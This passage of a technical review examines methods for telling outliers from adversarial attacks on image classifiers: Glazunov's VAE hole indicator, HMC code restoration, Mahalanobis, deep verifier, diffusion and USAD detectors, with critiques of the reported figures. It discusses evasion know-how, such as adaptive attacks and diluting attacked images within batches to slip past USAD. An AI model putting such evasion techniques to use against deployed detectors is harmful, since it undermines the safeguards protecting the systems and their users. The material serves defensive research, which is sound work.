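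Glazunov concludes that attacks transfer from classifiers to generative models. An attack made against one network can often work on others trained for the same task, which lets an attacker fool a network without access to it. This is called transferability. Glazunov suggests that networks trained on the same data develop similar internal representations.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because any visible noise might raise the hole indicator. It lacks a control with random noise of the same size as each attack. If random noise produced equally high scores, damage to the image would explain them without assuming that the VAE shares the classifier's weaknesses. The attack tests also don't compare the indicator with other scores, though Glazunov does show a histogram in which an ordinary VAE's likelihood fails to detect FGSM images.

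### Why small changes are harder to detect

FGSM at a strength of 0.3 can change all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, a total change of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in Euclidean distance. If an optimised attack produces the wrong label with a total change of only 2, its squared error is about eighteen times smaller.

The derivation of the hole indicator shows that the score depends on the part of the reconstruction residual that a change in the code could affect. With ten latent dimensions, the decoder can adjust its output near a given code in only ten directions. If an attack's change pointed in a random direction, about 11% of its length would lie within those ten, or about 0.95 for the FGSM change and 0.23 for the optimised one. Normal images have residuals too, so the smaller contribution can easily disappear in the ordinary variation between inliers.

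An attack can also raise the score by moving the latent code, but the Lipschitz limit caps how far the code can move in proportion to the size of the change in the image. Someone attacking a classifier has no particular reason to move the code as far as this limit allows, since they are optimising against a different network.

Glazunov ranks the attacks accordingly, with FGSM the easiest to detect, JSMA in between and CW the hardest. His results on MNIST and SVHN fit this order, but on Fashion-MNIST JSMA is the hardest to detect by 11 points. JSMA limits the number of pixels it alters but not the total change. A few strongly altered pixels may stand out less on patterned clothing than on the plain background of a digit, although he did not test this.

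### Do the attacked codes lie in holes?

The hole indicator detects attacks, and Glazunov infers from this that they land in holes. But the indicator can also be high without a hole, as in the earlier example of a misplaced code.

His experiment on the positions of codes gives more direct evidence. He trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST with a different prior, a mixture of normal distributions, so that the training codes formed clusters with known centres. He left out the Lipschitz limit so that attacked codes could move freely. He then measured the distance from each code to the nearest cluster centre under FGSM attacks of increasing strength.

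The attacked codes moved further away as the attack grew stronger. The distance axis in the plots, which cover all types of input, runs to about 3 at an attack strength of 0.1, about 8 at 0.3 and about 10 at 0.5. Glazunov compares weak attacks to near outliers and strong attacks to far outliers.

This shows that strong attacks end up far from the training codes, but a distant code is not necessarily in a hole. Glazunov and Zarras count an empty region as a hole only if the prior gives it relatively high density. A mixture prior has most of its density near the cluster centres, so a code 8 units from the nearest centre is outside the region the prior covers unless the clusters are very wide. Distance from a centre also doesn't account for the cluster's width, so the same distance may be normal for one cluster and extreme for another.

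Attacks on the encoder don't need holes in the latent space. In an example from Kos and colleagues, the attacker gives a picture of a kitten the same code as a payment request. If the model was trained on documents like the request, that code lies among the training codes.

In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) instead propose that an attack moves the code to a place where the true posterior p(z|x) is low, a hypothesis that covers this case. The true posterior is specific to a single image, whereas a hole depends on the aggregated posterior, which covers the whole training set. Suppose the codes of shoes lie around −1 and those of shirts around 1. An attack that moves a shoe's code to 1 puts it in a dense part of the aggregated posterior, but the true posterior for that shoe is close to zero there. The hole indicator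 may still be high, because it responds to misplaced codes wherever they lie.

### Moving a code back

The defence that Kuzina and colleagues propose relies on the decoder. An encoder attack changes the code a lot but the image very little. Codes that decode to the original picture therefore still give the altered image a fairly high likelihood, and the decoder's gradients can help to find them. By Bayes' rule, the density to search is

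p(z|x) ∝ p(x|z) p(z)

They draw samples from it by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). As in the stochastic version that Glazunov and Zarras used to sample decoder weights, a particle moves over a landscape, but here its position is the code z. Its height, or potential energy, is low where the code is probable:

U(z) = −log p(x|z) − log p(z)

The particle also has a momentum r with one component per latent dimension, which gives it kinetic energy:

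K(r) = ½ rᵀr

The total energy is H = U + K. One HMC iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum r from a standard normal distribution.
2. Move the particle in L small steps of size η. Each step first changes r by −(η/2)∇U(z), then changes z by ηr, and then changes r by −(η/2)∇U(z) at the new position.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). Otherwise, return to the starting position.

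Kuzina et al. and Glazunov both print the kinetic energy with a minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the particle would then accelerate towards less probable codes. A positive sign also matches a momentum drawn from a standard normal distribution.

A one-dimensional example shows the method at work. Let the probable codes follow a standard normal distribution, so U(z) = z²/2, and suppose an attack has put the code at z = 3. With a random momentum of 0.5 and steps of size 0.5, the particle moves as follows:

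| Step | Code z | Momentum r | Total energy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 0.50 | 4.63 |
| 1 | 2.88 | −0.97 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 2.03 | −2.20 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −2.87 | 4.36 |

The energy has fallen slightly because the steps are not infinitely small, so the method accepts the new code with probability 1. The particle has gained speed on the way down, but the next iteration discards that speed and draws a new momentum. Repeated iterations therefore tend to settle among the probable codes instead of swinging back up the other side.

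Kuzina and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the restored codes can be from the original ones. Call the original image x and the attacked one x*. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, is at most the sum of three terms:

- the distance between the HMC samples and the true posterior for x*, which vanishes as the number of iterations grows
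- the error of the encoder's approximation for the original image, √(½ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)))
- a term for the attack itself, which shrinks faster than the square root of the size of the change

The third part holds only in the limit of very small changes, so the theorem gives no guarantee against a strong attack.

### How well restoration works

Kuzina and colleagues measure success with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which compares the local contrast and structure of two images at several resolutions, as well as their brightness. Identical images score 1. The table gives the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, for encoder attacks on 50 images. Color MNIST contains digits in seven artificial colours.

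| Data | Largest change per pixel | Without HMC | With HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Color MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Color MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

They also checked the hypothesis itself on MNIST by comparing the true posterior density of the original code with that of the attacked code. The ratio of the two densities can be computed without estimating p(x), because p(x) cancels. The gap between the densities narrowed after HMC, which supports the idea that restoration moves codes to places more probable for the original image.

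The restored codes were less useful for classification. With a simple classifier trained on the codes of MNIST digits, HMC raised accuracy under an attack of strength 0.1 from 8% to 25%. But it lowered accuracy from 90% to 76% on unaltered digits and from 78% to 56% on unaltered images of clothes. The paper's claim that performance on normal inputs does not suffer therefore holds for reconstruction error but not for classification accuracy. Glazunov's algorithm largely avoids this problem by applying HMC only to inputs that the hole indicator flags.

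### The three-way algorithm

Outliers and attacked images can both have high hole indicators, so Glazunov adds a second test, based on the idea that a better code exists for an attacked image but not for an outlier. For example, a digit altered by an encoder attack still looks like a digit, so a VAE trained on digits can reproduce it from a suitable code, but the VAE has no suitable code for a shoe.

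For an input x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode x to get a code z, and decode z to get a reconstruction x′.
2. Compute the hole indicator. If it is below its threshold, answer "inlier" and stop.
3. Otherwise, run several iterations of HMC from z, and decode the final code to get a restored image x_HMC.
4. Compute the MS-SSIM gain, | MS-SSIM(x, x_HMC) − MS-SSIM(x, x′) |.
5. If the gain is above a second threshold, answer "attack". If not, answer "outlier".

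A detector doesn't have the original image, so the algorithm compares both reconstructions with the input it received. The gain is therefore similar to likelihood regret, but it measures a change in image similarity instead of an improvement in the ELBO.

Glazunov reports average similarities for several kinds of input. The table shows them before and after HMC, with the change as a signed number.

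| Input | MNIST model | Change | Fashion-MNIST model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack, 0.1 | 0.43 → 0.85 | +0.42 | 0.41 → 0.60 | +0.19 |
| Encoder attack, 0.2 | 0.30 → 0.67 | +0.37 | 0.25 → 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Encoder attack, 0.3 | 0.25 → 0.64 | +0.39 | 0.19 → 0.38 | +0.19 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0.43 → 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.28 → 0.17 | −0.11 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 0.26 → 0.27 | +0.01 | 0.19 → 0.24 | +0.05 |
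| CW | 0.18 → 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.33 → 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Outliers: clothes or digits | 0.03 → 0.09 | +0.06 | 0.18 → 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Outliers: KMNIST | 0.21 → 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.20 → 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Outliers: white images | 0.03 → 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.21 → 0.17 | −0.04 |

He does not give a value for the second threshold, but 0.15 would suit these averages. Four inputs to the MNIST model, each with the average values for its type, would then have these results:

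- An unaltered digit with a low hole indicator passes at step 2 as an inlier, and the algorithm never runs HMC.
- A digit altered by the weakest encoder attack goes from a similarity of 0.43 to 0.85. The gain of 0.42 is above the threshold, so the answer is "attack".
- A picture of clothing goes from 0.03 to 0.09. The gain is 0.06, so the answer is "outlier".
- A digit altered by the CW attack goes from 0.18 to 0.20. The gain is only 0.02, so the algorithm wrongly answers "outlier".

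### What the gains can and cannot separate

On MNIST, encoder attacks have average gains of 0.37 to 0.42, far above the 0.05 to 0.07 for outliers. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains are 0.19 to 0.20 for encoder attacks and 0.01 to 0.05 for outliers. Classifier attacks overlap with outliers, with gains of 0.01 to 0.09 on MNIST and 0.05 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST, so no threshold on the gain would reliably separate the two.

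Glazunov acknowledges in the chapter that the MS-SSIM gain alone cannot separate outliers from classifier attacks. However, the abstract on the thesis's back cover claims that the scores "reliably distinguish between inliers, outliers, and adversarial attacks", and the summary claims that they also accurately separate two kinds of attack. The results support a narrower claim, that on average the gain separates encoder attacks from the other abnormal inputs.

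The failure matters because the filter is meant to protect a classifier. An operator who wants to know whether someone is attacking the classifier would see a typical attack of this kind labeled "outlier". The confusion doesn't matter to an operator who rejects every flagged input.

A likely reason is that classifier attacks leave HMC little to repair. They don't target the encoder, so its code for the attacked image may already be about as good as any other. The decoder can't reproduce the attack's noise from any code, and MS-SSIM is very sensitive to such noise on a plain background. For example, suppose an attack adds faint speckle to a black patch by raising half its pixels to 0.1. With the usual constants, the part of MS-SSIM that compares contrast and structure falls from 1 to about 0.26 at the finest resolution. So even a perfect reconstruction of the original digit could have a low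 similarity to the attacked image.

One could test this by comparing the restored image with the original, as Kuzina and colleagues do. If the two were similar, HMC would have found a good code, and the problem would be comparing the restored image with a noisy input. Glazunov doesn't report that comparison with the original.

The sizes of the attacks may also differ. He doesn't say whether the limit on his encoder attacks applies to each pixel or to the total change. If it applies to the total, an encoder attack of strength 0.1 is far smaller than an FGSM attack of strength 0.1, which can reach a total of 2.8. That could explain why both start at a similarity of 0.43 on MNIST but only the encoder attack recovers. CW's starting similarity of 0.18 on MNIST is also surprisingly low for an attack designed to change the image as little as possible, and is below even that of FGSM at 0.3.

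### Losses counted as gains

Restoration should make an attacked image's reconstruction more similar to the input, but the absolute value in step 4 also counts a drop in similarity as a gain. Six of the twelve averages for outliers and classifier attacks are drops. The largest "gain" among them, 0.11 for FGSM on Fashion-MNIST, is a fall from 0.28 to 0.17.

Using the signed change would widen the margin between encoder attacks and everything else on Fashion-MNIST from 0.08 to 0.14. The lowest average for encoder attacks is +0.19, and the highest for anything else is +0.05.

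Using the absolute value of the change in similarity could misclassify more images than the averages suggest. Every gain Glazunov reports is the difference between two averages. Suppose HMC raises one outlier's similarity by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2. Their average change is zero, but with a threshold of 0.15 the algorithm would call both attacks.

### Missing error rates

The averages aren't enough to work out how often the algorithm would be right, because that also depends on how widely the changes vary between images. On Fashion-MNIST, encoder attacks raise similarity by 0.19 on average, and MNIST digits raise it by 0.05. Suppose both sets of changes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the algorithm uses the signed change with a threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.12. It would mislabel about 1% of each group if the standard deviation were 0.03,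 but 24% if it were 0.1. Glazunov reports neither the spread nor the share of inputs that the complete algorithm labels correctly.

Errors in the first stage reduce that share further, since the success rates of the two stages multiply. On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold that catches 80% of encoder attacks also flags about 9% of normal images. With 76% accuracy in the second stage, the two stages together would identify only 61% of the attacks.

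The tables include no gains for inliers, so it is also unclear how the algorithm would classify normal images flagged by mistake. It would call them outliers if their codes were already good, because HMC would change the similarity little. If the encoder had placed them badly, HMC might find much better codes, and the algorithm would then call them adversarial.

The second threshold is also hard to set. A value of 0.25 would work well for the MNIST averages but would label the average encoder attack on Fashion-MNIST an outlier. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each model, probably using examples of the attacks they want to catch. The tests of the gain leave out JSMA and all colour images.

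### Strong attacks and running time

Glazunov describes strong attacks as an unsolved problem. When an attack moves a code too far, HMC can't bring it back, and the input then resembles a far outlier. The reported gains for encoder attacks hardly change between strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, so his tables don't show where this failure begins. The restored images do get worse over that range, with similarity falling from 0.85 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.60 to 0.38 on Fashion-MNIST.

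Distance may be a problem for HMC because the particle has limited kinetic energy in each iteration. In ten dimensions, a random momentum has an average kinetic energy of 5, so a particle starting in a dip can rarely climb a ridge much more than 5 units high in a single iteration. The log-likelihood of an image can differ by tens of units between codes, and an attack that puts the code behind a ridge that high could keep it there for a very long time.

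More iterations improve the chances but take longer, and Kuzina and colleagues tried up to 1,000. Each small step within an iteration requires the gradient of the decoder's output, so 100 iterations of 20 steps would need about 2,000 gradient calculations for one image. Only flagged inputs need these calculations, but Glazunov warns that the delay may still rule out real-time use.

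## How do other methods detect outliers and adversarial examples together?

Unlike Glazunov's VAE filter, most methods for detecting both outliers and attacks on a classifier use class labels, the classifier itself, or both. This lets them compare an image with the class that the classifier gives it.

### Distance to the nearest class

The common reference point is a detector by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works in the classifier's own feature space. Let f(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer. The method computes the mean μ_c of f(x) for each class c, and pools all classes to estimate one covariance matrix Σ. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

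M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 within a class and another has 0.5, an image 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores 1, and an image 2 units away along the second scores 16.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that sharing one covariance matrix across classes avoids numerical problems when classes have few examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer in these experiments has 512 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse.

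If the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share a covariance, Bayes' rule gives exactly a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can have features with any distribution, so Lee and colleagues checked that assigning images to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax. This shows that the class means are well placed, but gives little information about the edges of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

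Two additions improve the score. One shifts each input slightly in the direction that lowers M, and the other sums the scores from several layers using learned weights. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 89.9% for the highest softmax probability, 93.9% for the basic score and 99.1% with both additions.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shifts inputs in the opposite direction from Lee and colleagues, towards a more abnormal score, because it finds that inliers' scores are more stable than outliers'. A very small shift changes a score by the same amount in either direction, so Lee and colleagues' shift should help when inliers' scores respond more strongly, and the 2025 shift should help when outliers' scores do. Each approach can be right for its own scores and networks, but not for every score.

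The layer weights come from a logistic regression trained on examples of normal and abnormal inputs. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet, by the type of abnormal examples used to train the regression. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary.

| Inliers | Abnormal inputs | Weights set on the same kind | Weights set on FGSM attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1 | 95.5 |
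| CIFAR-10 | CW | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 91.8 | 91.0 |

The higher figures come from a detector tuned separately for each row, so they aren't evidence that one detector handles outliers and attacks together. The last column is a closer test of that claim, and its results for outliers on CIFAR-100 are 14 to 16 points lower.

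The method is still a competitive baseline, but it is no longer the best. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), it scored 88% on PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, and 88.9% on SVHN. Softmax confidence scored only 2.3% on the same attacks, because they make the classifier assign very high confidence to the wrong class. A simpler measurement, how far an image's features move when the image changes slightly, scored 89% to 94% across three attack strengths.

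### Why a class label helps

An attacked image can look normal overall and still not fit the predicted class. Suppose a generative model covers cats and dogs, which are equally common. Typical images have a log-likelihood of about −100 under their own class, with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker alters a cat image so that a separate classifier labels it a dog, and the altered image has a log-likelihood of −105 as a cat and −160 as a dog. Averaging the likelihoods over the two classes gives a log p(x) of about −105.7, which is ordinary. But −160 is six standard deviations below the average for dogs, so the attack can be detected from p(x | dog).

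Strictly, this test detects wrong labels. It would also flag an unaltered image of a cat that the classifier mistook for a dog, and it would pass an attacked image of a cat that the classifier still labelled correctly. Both behaviours seem desirable in a filter. The label helps less with outliers, which belong to no class, so detecting them still depends on the model giving them a low likelihood under every class.

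The test also needs a likelihood that depends strongly on what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that much of a flow's likelihood comes from predicting pixels from their neighbours, which works about as well for cats as for dogs. One way to check a model is to classify images by the class with the highest likelihood, because a model that is often wrong can't reliably correct a classifier.

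### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, use the generative model as the classifier. Their deep Bayes classifier is a VAE that models images and labels jointly. For each class, it estimates log p(x, y_c) by importance sampling with ten codes, and it chooses the class with the highest value. Three rules reject suspicious inputs:

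- Marginal detection rejects an image if log p(x) is too low.
- Logit detection rejects it if log p(x, y) is too low for the class y that the classifier chose.
- Divergence detection rejects it if the predicted class probabilities differ too much from the average for that class, for example because they are unusually uncertain.

When the generative model is itself the classifier, the first two rules are almost the same. The marginal p(x) is the sum of p(x, y_c) over all C classes, and the chosen class has the largest term, so

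log p(x, y) ≤ log p(x) ≤ log p(x, y) + log C

For ten classes, the two log-likelihoods differ by at most 2.3. The cat in the example could not be misclassified as a dog by this classifier, which chooses "dog" only if that class explains the image better. A successful attack must therefore produce an image that is ambiguous or fits both classes badly, or exploit an error in the model. Logit detection adds much more when it checks a separate classifier.

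Li, Bradshaw and Sharma report that their generative classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary ones and that the rejection rules worked against many attacks. The attacker could compute gradients through the classifier but didn't know about the rejection rules. The tests used MNIST and a two-class problem, aeroplanes against frogs, where the generative classifiers were over 90% accurate. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of these classifiers were less than 50% accurate even without an attack, and a much deeper autoregressive model reached 72.4%. By the check above, these likelihoods are too insensitive to content to verify labels on ordinary photographs.

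To address the problem on CIFAR-10, the paper combines the generative classifier with features from VGG16, a conventional classifier. The combination withstood several attacks much better than VGG16 alone. For outliers with high likelihoods, the paper suggests also rejecting images whose likelihood is too high, similar to the typicality test, but leaves this to future work.

### Deep Verifier Networks

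*Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the label test to any existing classifier. It trains a VAE whose decoder receives both a code z and a class label y. At test time, y is the classifier's predicted label, and the score is an estimate of log p(x|y) from 100 codes. The VAE uses nothing else from the classifier, so a developer can replace the classifier without retraining the VAE.

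The decoder could ignore the label if the code already contained the class. Training therefore penalises the mutual information between the code z and the label y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method also replaces the standard normal prior with an estimate of the aggregated posterior, so an input gets a lower likelihood if its code falls in a region with no training codes.

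Che and colleagues argue that this catches outliers wherever their codes lie. If the code is in an empty region, its low density reveals the outlier. If it is among the training codes, the decoder should generate a normal image of class y, which will not match the outlier. This avoids Glazunov's assumption that outliers fall into holes. But it assumes that the decoder can only generate normal images, and VAEs sometimes reconstruct anomalies well.

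The reported results on outliers are slightly better than those of the Mahalanobis detector. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against SVHN was 98.8%, compared with 98.4%. There are reasons to doubt these figures:

- Che and colleagues say that they choose the threshold using inliers alone. Yet the 98.8% falls to 86.3% when attacks replace outliers as validation examples. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so some other setting must have changed.
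- For CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, the ResNet results include a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers and rejects 97.2% of outliers. Accuracy at that threshold is at least 95%, whatever the mix of inputs. The reported accuracy is 94.3%, although the 2020 preprint of *Deep Verifier Networks* defines it as the best over all thresholds.
- A version that uses Glow instead of the VAE scored over 98% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Without labels, Glow gives house numbers far higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, and nothing about adding a label obviously reverses so large a gap.

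### A VAE with one cluster per class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, build the label into the latent space. The prior is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class. With an encoder f, a decoder g, and fixed-variance noise ε, training minimises

‖x − g(f(x) + ε)‖² + α ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

The second term pulls each image's code towards the centre μ_y of its class. For MNIST, the centres are about 1.41 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the classes barely overlap. The model assigns each image to the class whose centre is nearest its code. It rejects the image if the code is too far from that centre or the reconstruction error is too large.

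An attacker will find it hard to satisfy both limits. To get a 2 classified as a 6, the attacker must move its code close to the centre for sixes, but the decoder then draws a 6, which doesn't match an input that still looks like a 2. The defence fails if some code near the centre for sixes decodes to a 2. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such holes are rare because the fixed noise covers the space around each centre during training. They want as few holes as possible near the centres, whereas Glazunov relies on holes to expose attacks.

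On unaltered MNIST digits, the model classified 97.97% correctly, rejected 1.81% and got 0.22% wrong. On SVHN, it got 4.58% wrong. Under FGSM attacks of increasing strength on the MNIST encoder, the model accepted and misclassified at most 3.89% of digits.

They also ran an adaptive attack, with full knowledge of the decoder and both limits, on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and SVHN. The model either correctly classified or rejected every attacked image. The SVHN result is not convincing evidence of robustness, because the model should have accepted and misclassified about 46 of 1,000 random images even before any attack. Either they used only images that the model already got right, or their attack search was too weak to preserve even the existing errors.

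This model nearly produces a three-way output. For a rejected image, it searches the latent space for the code whose decoded image is closest to the input, running the search once from each class centre. If the best code satisfies both limits, the model treats the image as attacked and gives it the class of that code. Otherwise, it rejects the image as a fooling image, one that shows nothing recognisable. Glazunov's later algorithm uses the same idea.

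The search recovered the right class for 97% of digits under the weakest FGSM attack and 87% under the strongest. It also recovered 110 of the 181 unaltered digits that the model had rejected, so the "attacked" label means that the search can repair an input, whether or not it was attacked. The fooling images were random noise optimised to resemble a class, so the results don't show how the model handles photographs or drawings from another dataset.

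### Diffusion models as detectors of attacks

One way to look for attacks without using labels or the classifier is to use a diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that this gradient is unreliable when measured on a single version of an image, so they perturb the image in various ways and average the gradients. They call this average the expected perturbation score.

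Zhang, Liu and colleagues then compare the result with those of normal images by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function k that measures how similar two vectors are, the squared MMD between groups A and B is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ come from A, and b and b′ from B. If B is a single test image and k is the usual Gaussian similarity, the second term is 1 and the first is the same for every test. The detector then simply flags images whose averaged gradients are unlike those of normal images.

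*DiffDefense* (2023) uses reconstruction error instead. Its diffusion model reconstructed normal images more easily than attacked ones, and the AUROC was at least 99% for five attacks, including FGSM and PGD. An attack probably adds fine detail, which makes an image harder to reconstruct. However, reconstruction error can fail to detect outliers that are simple images, such as house numbers.

These detectors have known weaknesses. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that improving detection often slows each decision, and that even well-trained detectors perform poorly on adversarial images made by GANs or diffusion models. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks based on diffusion can defeat the expected perturbation score.

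### USAD: testing a batch of inputs

USAD tests whether a batch of inputs has the same feature distribution as known normal images, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer and no diffusion model. Earlier tests of this kind used MMD, which mainly detects a shift in the average. Zhou and colleagues measure two other properties.

The first is how widely the features spread. With a Gaussian similarity k, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two images in a group. If normal images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the batch has 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The statistic is the squared difference between the spreads, 0.09.

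The second measure is how sensitive the features are to noise. The method adds random noise to each image several times and computes the covariance of the resulting features. It then uses MMD to compare the batch's covariances with those of the normal images. Noise should change the features of attacked images more, because these images tend to lie close to a boundary between classes.

USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for the correlation between them. To set the threshold, it mixes the batch with the normal images, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the combined statistic. It sets the threshold so that 95% of the recomputed values fall below it, which limits false alarms to about 5% of normal batches.

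The table gives the percentage of batches flagged for PGD attacks of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Each adaptive attack targets the test named in its column.

| Batch | Spread only | Sensitivity only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attacked images | 100 | 48.6 | 100 |
| 10 attacked images, adaptive attack | 18.6 | 38.8 | 81.8 |
| 20 attacked images, adaptive attack | 32.6 | 71.4 | 99.8 |
| 20 attacked and 30 normal images | 99.8 | 14.2 | 90.0 |
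| 10 attacked and 40 normal images | 77.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| 50 normal images | 6.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Combining the tests makes USAD much harder to evade, but it also weakens detection when attacks are rare. An attacker who mixes ten attacked images with forty normal ones evades detection about two-thirds of the time, even without adapting the attack. The spread test alone would catch most of these batches, but its detection rate drops sharply against an adaptive attack.

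USAD can't tell outliers from attacks. It only tests whether a batch differs from normal images, so a harmless change in the inputs, such as a new camera, may also raise the alarm. It also doesn't identify which images in the batch caused the alarm.

### Should an attacked inlier count as an outlier?

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reject the aim that these methods share. Their detector should flag only images of unfamiliar things, whether or not someone has attacked the images. They count a picture of a cat with a little added noise as an inlier because it still shows a cat, so they consider flagging it a mistake.

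This method trains a new classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels. It represents images in two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and its training favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. An image's score is the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as inliers, averaged over six outlier datasets. ATD is an earlier method that also trains on attacked images.

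| Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Average of all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.8 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 77.5 |
| ATD | 94.2 | 90.7 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| Sharpness-aware defence | 95.8 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

Training on attacked images accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the AUROC under PGD drops from 94.7% to 78.7%. Without the sharpness-aware step, the AUROC stays at 94.7%, but the share of false positives rises slightly.

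The Mahalanobis detector's 73.6% under FGSM doesn't contradict the 99.9% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same type of attack, because the two figures come from different tests. Lee and colleagues tested whether attacked inliers score higher than normal inliers, while Li, Chang and Chen tested whether outliers score higher than attacked inliers. A detector that gives attacked inliers the same high scores as outliers would do very well on the first test and no better than chance on the second. Some of the gap may also come from attacks that make outliers look normal, which the 2025 method is meant to withstand too.

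If flagged images are rejected, which aim is better depends on whether the classifier is robust. If the classifier is easy to fool, rejecting an attacked image of a cat is safer, because letting it through means accepting a wrong label. If the classifier still recognises the cat, rejecting the image loses a correct answer, and an attacker could exploit this to block legitimate images. A low outlier score for an attacked inlier is therefore useful only when the classifier is also robust. A three-way output would serve both aims, because the operator could reject outliers and decide separately what to do with attacks.

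### What each method needs

"Labels" in the table means class labels used to train the detector, beyond those used to train the classifier.

| Method | Labels | Access to the classifier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes, plus sample abnormal inputs | Features and gradients | Two-way: normal or abnormal |
| Deep Bayes | Yes | Is the classifier | Two-way: accept or reject |
| Deep Verifier Networks | Yes | Predicted label only | Two-way: accept or reject |
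| Gaussian-mixture VAE | Yes, though some can be missing | Is the classifier | Nearly three-way: accept, relabel or reject |
| Expected perturbation score | No | None | Two-way: normal or attacked |
| USAD | No, but needs known normal images | Features | Two-way, for a whole batch |
| Sharpness-aware defence | Yes | Trains its own | Two-way: inlier (attacked or not) or outlier |
| Glazunov's VAE filter | No | None | Three-way, but labels most classifier attacks as outliers |

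## How far can the reported results be trusted?

A detector's published AUROC depends on which inliers and outliers its developers chose, which competing detectors they ran and how they set its parameters. Any of these choices can raise the figure without making the detector more useful.

### What the usual image pairs test

Images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels contain little detail, and many standard pairs of datasets differ in simple ways, such as background or texture. For example, Glazunov and Zarras tested the digits 0 and 1 against clothing. Counting bright pixels would probably have separated many of these images, because clothes usually fill more of the frame.

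Wang and colleagues found that their white noise test did well on most standard dataset pairs, even with a plain normal distribution as its model. They then built a harder pair to see which scores respond to image content, using CIFAR-10 images as inliers and images from the non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. Both datasets come from the same collection of small web images, so they differ less in texture and background. The table gives AUROC in percent.

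| Model | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Ratio to compressor | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 49 | 57 | 61 | 58 |
| Normal distribution | 56 | 59 | not tested | 60 |
| VAE, 64 latent dimensions | 51 | 55 | 64 | 84 |
| VAE, 512 latent dimensions | 59 | 58 | 73 | 80 |

With the normal distribution, the white noise test's score drops from 95% against house numbers to 60% here. The test does much better with a VAE, which suggests that the VAE has learned something about content that linear correlations don't capture.

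In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a GAN to generate images of two ImageNet classes as outliers and blends of the two as inliers. The white noise test no longer consistently beat the other scores, and plain likelihood did much better than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may need to design a detector for each problem, using what they know about the likely outliers.

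Dataset pairs with simple differences are still useful. X-rays from another hospital may differ only in such details, which can be enough to cause errors in a diagnostic model. But a detector that flags images from a different scanner may still miss an unfamiliar disease.

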